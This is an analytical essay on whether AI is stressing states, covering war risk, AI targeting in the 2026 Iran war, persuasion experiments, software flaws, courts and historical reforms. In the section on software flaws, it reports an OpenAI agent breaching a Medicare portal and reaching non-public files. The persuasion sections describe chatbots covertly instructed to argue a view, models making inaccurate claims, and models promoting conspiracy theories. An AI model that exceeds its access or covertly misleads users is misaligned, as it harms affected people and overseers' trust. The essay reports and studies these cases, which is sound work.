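Russia suffered two disastrous wars within 15 years. Defeat by Japan in 1904–05 helped set off a revolution, but the tsar made peace, promised an elected parliament, and put down the revolt with an army that mostly stayed loyal. The First World War lasted much longer. At its start the government gave up its vodka monopoly, which had supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and then printed money to cover its spending. When bread protests began in the capital early in 1917, the soldiers stationed there refused to keep shooting at the crowds and joined them. The tsar abdicated about a week later.

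The First World War was a much larger shock to Russia than the war with Japan, so we can't tell from the revolutions of 1905 and 1917 how much Russia's internal strain contributed. France is a better comparison because it lost a larger share of its population than Russia did, and many of its soldiers also mutinied in 1917, long before victory was in sight. The French army regained control by providing better food, granting more leave and executing some soldiers, and the republic survived. This suggests that a state's condition matters along with the size of the shock, although France also had richer allies to borrow from.

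*The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about collapse in general. But in Qing China, foreign wars had no significant relationship with internal wars.

A foreign threat can also push elites to compromise, as it did in early Rome. After Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, the king's ministers began to abolish serfdom and opened the officer corps to commoners. During the First World War, governments needed millions of soldiers and workers and had to offer them something in return. The United States raised its top income tax rate from 7% to 77%, and in 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30.

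But compromise can come too late. In 1791 Polish reformers passed a constitution that strengthened a weak state. Russia invaded the following year, before the reforms could take full effect, and by 1795 Poland's neighbors had divided up the whole country.

### Why a fast shift in power can lead to war

The attack on Poland fits a general theory of why states fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is destructive. Two states could both gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly the settlement a war would produce, so a good explanation of war has to show what prevents such an agreement.

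One obstacle is that leaders have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his side's chances at 50%. Japan couldn't correct this mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

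The other obstacle, the commitment problem, arises even when both sides agree about who is stronger. No world government exists to enforce agreements between states, so a state that is becoming stronger can't guarantee that it will keep to an agreement once it has more power.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance later, and a war takes 10 points from each side. Fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 points to the declining state. Later, the rising state will have a 70% chance of winning, so it can expect 70 − 10 = 60 points from a war and will accept no less in a bargain. That leaves at most 40 points for the declining state, so it does better by attacking now.

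Both states would do better with a permanent split of 55 to 45 than by fighting now, since the rising state can expect only 30 points from a war. But the rising state would have good reason to demand more once it was stronger, and the declining state knows this. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily a future attack.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the danger depends on whether the shift in power is larger than the combined losses the two sides avoid by not fighting. Here the shift is 30 points and those losses are 20.

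| Declining state's chance of winning later | Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 50 | 40 | Attack |
| 45% | 10 | 50 | 55 | A bargain is possible |
| 30% | 20 | 40 | 50 | A bargain is possible |
| 30% | 60 | 0 | 90 | A bargain is possible |

The table shows the best terms the declining state could hope for. If the rising state bargained harder and offered less, a smaller shift in power could cause a war. The speed of the shift also matters, because a rising state can make large concessions while it is still weak. Over several decades, these may be worth more to its rival than a war, but if the shift takes only a year, there is little time to make them.

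An advantage to striking first can have the same effect. If each side has a 65% chance of winning when it attacks first and a 35% chance when it is attacked first, the gap is again 30 points, and neither can trust the other to wait.

In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong, which made them more willing to risk a war. But they also hoped that Russia would back down, so Fearon doubts that this fear alone could have caused the war. He thinks it probably combined with other causes to make war more likely, which is close to the amplifier claim.

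### Whether AI is causing such a shift

Rivalry between states was growing before AI had much military importance. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that world military spending rose by 9.4% in 2024, the steepest rise since at least the end of the Cold War. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and fighting in the Middle East explain much of the increase.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and argues that the risk of war is significant shortly before one state develops superintelligence. A rival might expect to be helpless afterwards, which would be a larger and faster shift in power than any in the table. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace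 by deterring attempts to dominate. But sabotage could also start a war if the target treated an attack on its data centers as an attack on the country.

The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 it also began requiring licenses for such chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

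More computing power does not directly translate into more military power, though, because armed forces have to test new software, train people to use it, and connect it to weapons. China can also build far more ships and drones than the United States. *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025), by researchers at the think tank RAND, examines several routes to war, including sudden shifts in power, and argues that AI will probably not cause a major war. No public evidence shows that AI has yet changed either country's chance of winning a war by anything like 30 percentage points.

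It is unclear whether the United States or China is the declining power. If American leaders expect China's industry to make it the stronger power, chip controls slow that rise and give them less reason to fight early. But if Chinese leaders expect AI to give the United States a decisive advantage, the same controls make the expected shift larger and give China more reason to act before it happens. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by sharing or limiting the sources of its new strength, whereas export controls withhold those sources from the rival.

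Taiwan makes rivalry over AI more dangerous because its factories produce most of the world's advanced chips. Fearon and Powell both discuss territory that is itself a source of military power, such as the Golan Heights, where one concession makes the next demand harder to resist. A war would probably wreck Taiwan's factories or cut them off from essential suppliers. An invasion would therefore be unlikely to give China a working chip industry, but it could still deprive China's rivals of Taiwan's chips.

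Leaders act on what they expect, and no one knows how much AI will change warfare. That uncertainty may discourage them from starting a war to prevent a shift in power, since the harm from the war is much more certain than the shift. It may also make them more likely to believe advisers who confidently predict that the other side is about to win.

### AI in the war on Iran

The American and Israeli attack on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, shows what AI already does in war. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It suggests targets, identifies the unit best placed to strike each one, and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir had added in late 2024, could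 rank targets by importance and produce new lists within minutes of a strike. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other AI companies.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Forces using it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Maven supported almost all American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

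On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Estimates of the number of people killed range from 156 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, and accounts of the cause differ.

- Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Staff then left it on an AI-generated target list without adequate checks. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology.
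- Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision.
- A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, not the victim of a stray missile, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

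These accounts may be compatible. An outdated record could have led Maven to recommend the school, a person could have approved the recommendation, and the missile could have hit where it was aimed. "Human error" would then be a correct but incomplete explanation, because people may check a recommendation less carefully when it comes from a system they trust. It is still unknown how much time the reviewers had, what Maven showed them, and whether anyone ignored a warning. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes reporting that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

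The American military could easily have provided enough people to check targets properly, even at speed. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 people, each working one eight-hour shift. Planners also usually choose the opening targets before a war begins. But an analyst in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) says commanders were under greater pressure to produce targets quickly. A military that uses the time it saves to strike more targets has no more time to check each one.

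Such mistakes are older than AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said that errors often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this type of error (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). AI may also help catch such errors. *Targeting Overhaul* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that the regional command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

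Fast targeting did not bring a quick victory. By July the American commander was reportedly warning that his forces had nearly run out of listed targets. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

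None of this shows that AI caused the war. New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump* (2026) emphasizes President Trump's belief that Iran was plotting to kill him. If fear of an Iranian nuclear weapon also played a part, that would fit the commitment problem, but the feared shift in power would have come from the weapon, not from AI. AI may have made the war look easier to win and with fewer losses, and leaders who expect few losses have less reason to bargain. To test that, historians would need to know what advisers told the president before he gave the order.

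### Armies that do not need citizens

If rulers once shared wealth and power because they needed soldiers, automated forces could give them less reason to share. A ruler who can fight a foreign war with drones needs fewer recruits. A ruler who used drones at home would no longer have to worry that troops might refuse to fire on a crowd, as Russian troops did in 1917.

Powell's theory also suggests a danger within countries, because groups there face the same commitment problem. Suppose citizens can still threaten the government today but expect automated police and soldiers to take that power away. The rulers may promise to go on sharing wealth, but nothing will force them to keep the promise later. The citizens are then in the position of the declining state, with a reason to revolt while they still can. However, they may not see this coming or manage to act together in time.

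History only partly supports the link between soldiers and shared power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both raised enormous armies without sharing power with their soldiers. Most of the decline in rulers' need for soldiers also happened before modern AI. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, around 9% of its population, and has about 1.3 million today, less than 0.4%. It ended the draft in 1973, but spending on pensions and health care continued to grow. Citizens still had votes, and the government still needed their work and taxes. AI would threaten this arrangement more if it replaced workers as well as soldiers, as Kulveit and colleagues warn it could.

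So far, drones have not replaced soldiers. Ukraine uses them in huge numbers but was so short of troops in 2024 that it lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25. Automated forces also need people to program, supply and repair them, and a ruler who depends on a few thousand technicians may be at greater risk of a coup. Voters also still influence wars in which few of them fight. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war on Iran, fought largely from the air, probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November midterm elections.

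### Reasons for restraint

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that a shift in power would lead the United States and China to war. In the last row of the table, each side loses 60 points by going to war, and attacking now is worth nothing to the declining state even though it would probably win. Both sides would lose far more in a nuclear war.

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence if it helped one country find and destroy another's nuclear weapons before they could be used. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, 2025) argues that this would be extremely hard even with advanced AI. Submarines and mobile launchers are difficult to track, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the weapons at the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. A country that feared such an attack could also build more weapons or make them harder to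 find. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism, but neither side gains much by breaking it.

Better intelligence could prevent some wars by correcting mistakes like Russia's in 1904, when it underestimated Japan. AI can count ships and missile launchers in satellite images far faster than people can. It can do less to reveal how good a rival's AI is, because satellite images don't show a model's abilities and its owners have good reasons to keep them secret. Surveillance that reassures one government about a rival's army could alarm the rival if it started to reveal where the rival's submarines were.

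Deterrence mainly protects countries that have nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, and Iran had neither. It is also expensive. Powell shows that if deterring an enemy forever costs enough, a state may prefer to fight and try to remove the threat. A state that can't afford either may collapse without going to war with its rival. By most estimates, the Soviet Union spent more than a tenth of its output on its military in the 1980s, and it broke up in 1991 without ever fighting the United States directly.

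## Public trust and the state's ability to function

The Soviet Union had millions of soldiers when it broke up, but few of them fought to save it. Afghanistan's government fell in a similar way in August 2021. On paper it had about 300,000 soldiers and police, several times as many as the Taliban. Many had gone unpaid or expected to lose once American forces left, and they surrendered or went home. A government has legitimacy if people accept its right to rule. A government without legitimacy has to force or pay people to do what they would otherwise do willingly.

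Some parts of government depend on trust more than others. The American tax agency estimates that people fail to report about 1% of their wages, which employers also report, but 55% of income that nobody else reports. A government with good records can therefore collect most taxes even from people who dislike it. Controlling an epidemic depends more on trust, because officials cannot check that everyone with a fever stays home. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) and found fewer infections where people trusted the government and, especially, each other. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 13% of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%.

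### Trust before and after chatbots

The broadest evidence on trust comes from *A Crisis of Political Trust*, in which Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues combined surveys from 1958 to 2019. They used 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, with over five million responses, according to *Study Shows A Decline In Trust In Democracy Globally*, a summary of their work. In democracies, trust in parliaments, governments and parties fell, while trust in the police, civil service and legal system held steady or rose.

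This difference matters in an emergency, when people mostly deal with police officers, nurses and local officials. There are exceptions in both directions. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* lists six countries where political trust rose, including Denmark, Ecuador and New Zealand. It also reports falling trust in the legal system in much of eastern Europe and Latin America and, more recently, in the United States. Will Jennings, quoted in the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), points out that people still strongly support democratic ideals, so their distrust may be about how politicians behave.

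These surveys end three years before ChatGPT appeared, but US polling continues past its release. In 1958, 73% of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. According to the Pew Research Center, 20% did in spring 2022 and 17% in September 2025. So 53 of the 56 points of decline came before ChatGPT, and most of those 53 came between 1964 and 1980, before social media.

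Trust in Britain has fluctuated more. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of people who "almost never" trust governments to put the country before their party rose from about 12% in 1986 to 40% in 2009, after a scandal over politicians' expenses. It fell to 23% early in the pandemic, then reached a record 45% in 2023. More scandals, high inflation and long hospital waiting lists are simpler explanations for the last rise than chatbots, which arrived during the same period.

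Polarization also predates generative AI, and it has not grown everywhere. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how much more warmly people in 12 rich countries felt toward their own party than toward others. In the United States, the gap grew from about 27 points on a 100-point scale in 1978 to 46 in 2016. It grew more slowly in France and Canada, and shrank in Germany, Britain and Japan. The internet reached all these countries, so it can't be the whole explanation.

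### How well AI persuades people who agree to talk to it

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion. The researchers paid nearly 77,000 British adults to chat with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about nine points on a 100-point scale. A month after chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

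The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the more claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 16 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Telling a model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people.

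Opinions about candidates are harder to change. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the chats moved support by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the shift remained after a month. By comparison, they put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

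AI can also be more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more. When AI had to match the debaters' message length and writing speed, its advantage disappeared. The advantage therefore seems to come from speed and volume, which a government or party could buy for far less than it would cost to hire debaters.

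Political unrest depends more on what people do than on what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that chats with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chats that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed. So AI could add to unrest by getting angry people to act, even if it changed nobody's mind. But signing a petition is quick and safe, while joining a riot can lead to prison, and no experiment has tested whether AI can persuade people to do anything close to that.

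### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in all of these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to do this only when the subject came up naturally.

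After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a broader measure of attitudes, the effect was small but statistically significant. Among other participants, a single open conversation about the payment moved support by 21 points. The hidden arguments had less effect partly because people rarely gave the chatbot a chance to make them. Even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged users to discuss the economy, 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw such a payment mentioned. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up were no more persuaded, so a passing remark also seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument.

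Users who received hidden persuasion found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that perceived bias also makes a chatbot less convincing.

A determined company could go further than this experiment, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. But it would still need people to talk to the model about politics. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

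### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Researchers found little sign that AI fakes disrupted the 2024 elections, though many people had expected them to. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the known cases they examined had no deceptive intent, and that someone could have made most of the rest cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute studied that year's British, French and European elections and found no evidence that AI disinformation had changed the results.

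AI-made advertising had become common by the American midterms of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting such ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The 2024 figure was so small, at most about $62,000, that this was more than 3,000 times as much. It was also less than 2% of the $10.8 billion the tracking firm AdImpact projected for all political advertising in the 2026 election cycle.

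Researchers had counted 220 AI-generated political ads by mid-October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Some put a candidate beside a polarizing politician such as Hillary Clinton (Political Wire, *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms*, 2026). Over 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Franz and Ridout blame this on a patchwork of state laws (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, 2026).

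Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90% of the ads, and Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Any effect the ads had was too small to outweigh everything else, including an unpopular war, though Republicans might have lost by more without them.

Fakes could damage trust without deceiving anyone. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama. More of them were uncertain about it than were deceived by it, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. Some distrust of social media is sensible, though, and the study did not test whether that distrust spreads to courts, health agencies or election officials.

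### Conspiracy theories during a crisis

Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to measuring trust, because many of these theories accuse officials of lying. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued against the theory (points out of 100) | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points out of 100) |
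|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary version | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

The model spread false beliefs about as easily as true ones unless someone told it to stick to the truth. Correcting the false claims afterwards left people believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. The newer GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. This protects people who use GPT-5.2, but not people who talk to a model chosen by a propagandist.

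Conspiracy theories are harder to counter in the first days of a crisis, because few facts are available. Within a week of the first attempt to kill Trump in 2024, half of Americans had heard claims that it was staged. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run in the days after that attack and after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. In both cases, talking to an AI reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about seven points, more than reading a list of known facts did. It also raised trust in the official account by five points after Kirk's death, but had no clear effect on trust after the attack on Trump, when officials had not yet given a clear explanation. Effects on later conspiracy beliefs were mixed.

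A health ministry could use such a chatbot in an epidemic. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method can work even when people think they are talking to a human. But as with AI propaganda, people have to be willing to talk to it, and those who most distrust the government may be the least likely to use a government chatbot.

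### Software flaws and the Medicare breach

People also judge a state by whether its services work, and those services now depend on software. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

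Most of these flaws existed before anyone found them, so finding them makes software safer if someone fixes them in time, but fixing them takes longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% were therefore fixed, although some of the reports may be recent.

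A software fix protects only those who install it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. A hospital or tax office with few technicians may struggle to install fixes at that pace.

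In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The direct harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

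The government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the delay, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also reports delays and worries within the government. For three months, the government could not warn citizens that someone had entered its systems, and a more damaging breach might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

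### Courts and other public services

The best measurements of AI's effect on a public institution come from American federal courts. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy analyzed more than 4.5 million civil cases from 2005 to 2026, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. People without a lawyer brought around 11% of cases for about two decades (TechRound's *AI Gave Everyone a Lawyer*), but 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. They filed 41,490 cases that year, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found almost the same increase.

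Each case also seems to create more work for the courts. Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI* reports Shah and Levy's finding that documents and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases rose by 158% per court. If the number of cases nearly doubled, each one produced about a third more entries than before. The cases are not ending any faster, so they take up more of the courts' time in total.

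AI's share of this increase is less certain. Shah and Levy ran software that detects AI-written text on 1,600 complaints and flagged about 18% of those from 2026. Even if that rate had applied to all 41,490 cases in 2025, and AI had prompted every flagged case, AI would explain only about 7,500 of some 20,000 extra cases. That estimate may be too low, because the software may miss text that people have rewritten and some people may use a chatbot only to learn how to sue. But Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such software a suspect research method. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that rising debt could also explain the increase. Such cases rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, when the economy was weak and today's chatbots did not exist.

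Some of the new cases are also a benefit, since many people with a good claim can't afford a lawyer. Whether they come away with more trust in the courts probably depends on how long they wait and whether the judge hears them fairly. If courts get more cases but no more judges, everyone will wait longer.

Other agencies faced floods of automated text before generative AI. In 2017 the US communications regulator received over 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Chatbots can word each fake comment differently, which makes fake comments harder to filter out.

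AI can also give a strained service more capacity. A Swedish trial randomly assigned over 100,000 women to public breast cancer screening with or without AI (Hernström et al., 2025). With AI, doctors found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read, without a significant increase in false alarms. Results for office work are weaker. In a British government trial, 20,000 civil servants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the time saved made staff more productive.

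### Whether AI has lowered trust

Low trust in elected politicians is a weakness in many democracies, but it is unclear how dangerous it is by itself. American trust in the federal government has been low for most of the past 50 years, and the state has survived several recessions, two long wars and a pandemic. The pandemic also suggests that distrust does more harm by weakening the response to an emergency than by starting one. The Political Stress Index gives distrust the same weight at all times, which may be too much in calm years and too little in an emergency.

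There is no good evidence so far that AI has lowered trust in governments. Trust has been falling for decades, the decline has not clearly sped up since 2022, and hidden persuasion in everyday use of AI has had very little effect. But national surveys could easily miss a small effect. A better test would be to follow the same people over several years and check whether trust falls more among those who see the most AI-made political content, while accounting for the possibility that distrustful people seek it out.

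The case that AI is straining public institutions is stronger, because courts and software maintainers already have more work than they did in 2022. This strain could also combine with other weaknesses. An indebted government is less able to hire judges and technicians, and if services get worse as a result, people have good reason to trust it less. The Swedish trial shows that the same government could use AI to do more with the staff it has. But testing and introducing a tool like that takes years, while people can already use chatbots to file lawsuits.

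## Reform and resistance as brakes on a crisis

The people who live under these pressures can also relieve them. A reaction such as reform, protest or regulation is corrective feedback if it reduces the pressure that provoked it. If workers strike over low pay and their employers raise it, the anger subsides. If the employers call in troops instead, the strike may end, but the workers are still poorly paid.

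In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer and colleagues study four societies that showed signs of a coming crisis and got through it with much less violence than most.

| Society | Main pressures | Main concessions | Who made them | How long relief lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 494–287 BC | Debt, scarce land, army service, closed offices | Tribunes, end of debt bondage, access to high office | Patrician officeholders, after mass walkouts | About 150 years |
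| England, from 1819 | Low pay, crowded cities, few voters | Wider vote, factory laws, cheaper grain | A divided Parliament | No revolution since |
| Russia, 1855–81 | Serfdom, war debts, resentful nobles | End of serfdom, new courts, more schools | The tsar, against many nobles | About 40 years at most |
| United States, about 1900–39 | Dangerous work, inequality, labor violence | Accident compensation, income tax, union rights | Presidents, Congress and some industrialists | Until the 1970s |

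### Rome and England

In 494 BC ordinary Romans, the plebeians, walked out of the city and occupied a nearby hill. They objected to rents, taxes and army service under a hereditary elite, the patricians, who held much of the best land and all the high offices. Farmers who borrowed to maintain their land while away fighting could end up in bondage to their creditors. Over the next two centuries the patricians gradually accepted tribunes who could defend plebeians, abolished debt bondage, shared the highest offices and, in 287 BC, let the plebeian assembly pass binding laws. Serious unrest did not return until 133 BC, when a group of senators murdered the tribune Tiberius Gracchus, who had tried to redistribute land.

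Hoyer and colleagues credit patricians who saw that they needed the plebeians as soldiers and farmers, which may be too generous. The main surviving accounts date from the first century BC, over 400 years after the first walkout, so nobody knows for sure what the patricians were thinking. In those accounts, plebeian leaders forced some of the biggest concessions, for example by blocking elections for years until plebeians could become consuls.

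In early 19th-century England, workers crowded into industrial cities where pay was low and work was dangerous, and few of them could vote. In 1819 cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd demanding the vote and killed at least 15 people. Parliament extended the vote to more property owners in 1832, and later limited factory hours and repealed tariffs that kept bread expensive. Unrest seems to have helped the reformers. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that they did better in the 1831 election in places near the Swing riots.

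Hoyer and colleagues get several details of this history wrong, and the errors make reform look faster and broader than it was. They write that the People's Charter, the list of demands that gave the Chartist movement its name, passed in 1838. The Chartists published the Charter that year, but Parliament rejected their petitions three times. They also write that all male citizens could vote from 1867. That year's law roughly doubled the electorate but left most men without a vote, and nearly all men got one only in 1918, 79 years after the first petition.

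The main purpose of the Poor Law of 1834 was to cut spending by making people enter harsh workhouses if they wanted help, though the article also presents it as an attempt to increase support for people out of work. Anger at the law helped to start the Chartist movement. The outcome also looks mild only if we consider England alone. Ireland had the same Parliament, and about a million people died there in the famine of 1845–52.

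### Russia and the United States

Alexander II became tsar in 1855, during a war in Crimea that Russia was losing, and inherited large debts and a restless peasantry. In 1856 he told Moscow's nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. He abolished it in 1861 (the article has 1862). To get the nobles' support, he made the former serfs pay for their land in installments meant to last 49 years, and many received less land than they had farmed before. Nobles were also worse off, and the number of estates they owned fell by 8% in 15 years.

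Hoyer and colleagues think the reforms calmed the country for a while, though they concede that Alexander may only have delayed the crisis. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015), the best statistical test, suggests that emancipation at first made unrest worse. It compared former serfs with other peasants and found a large increase in disturbances among the former serfs after 1861. Finkel and colleagues attribute this to disappointment with terms the nobles had influenced, and to higher hopes of what protest could achieve. A major revolt broke out in Russian-ruled Poland in 1863, and the army crushed it. Radicals assassinated Alexander in 1881, and the monarchy faced a revolution in 1905.

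The American case is the Progressive Era, which historians usually date from about 1890 to 1914. The article's abstract mistakenly places it in the "late 20th to early 21st centuries". Hoyer and colleagues date the crisis from 1914 to 1939, starting with a peak in violence between workers and employers. But they trace the change of course to 1902, when President Theodore Roosevelt mediated a coal strike with help from the banker J. P. Morgan.

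Some industrialists came to support reform after seeing what happened without it. In 1914 militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners in Colorado, and about 20 people died, many of them children. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a part owner of the mines, then began to promote elected worker representatives. Congress introduced an income tax in 1913, and in 1935 it protected the right to form unions and created old-age pensions.

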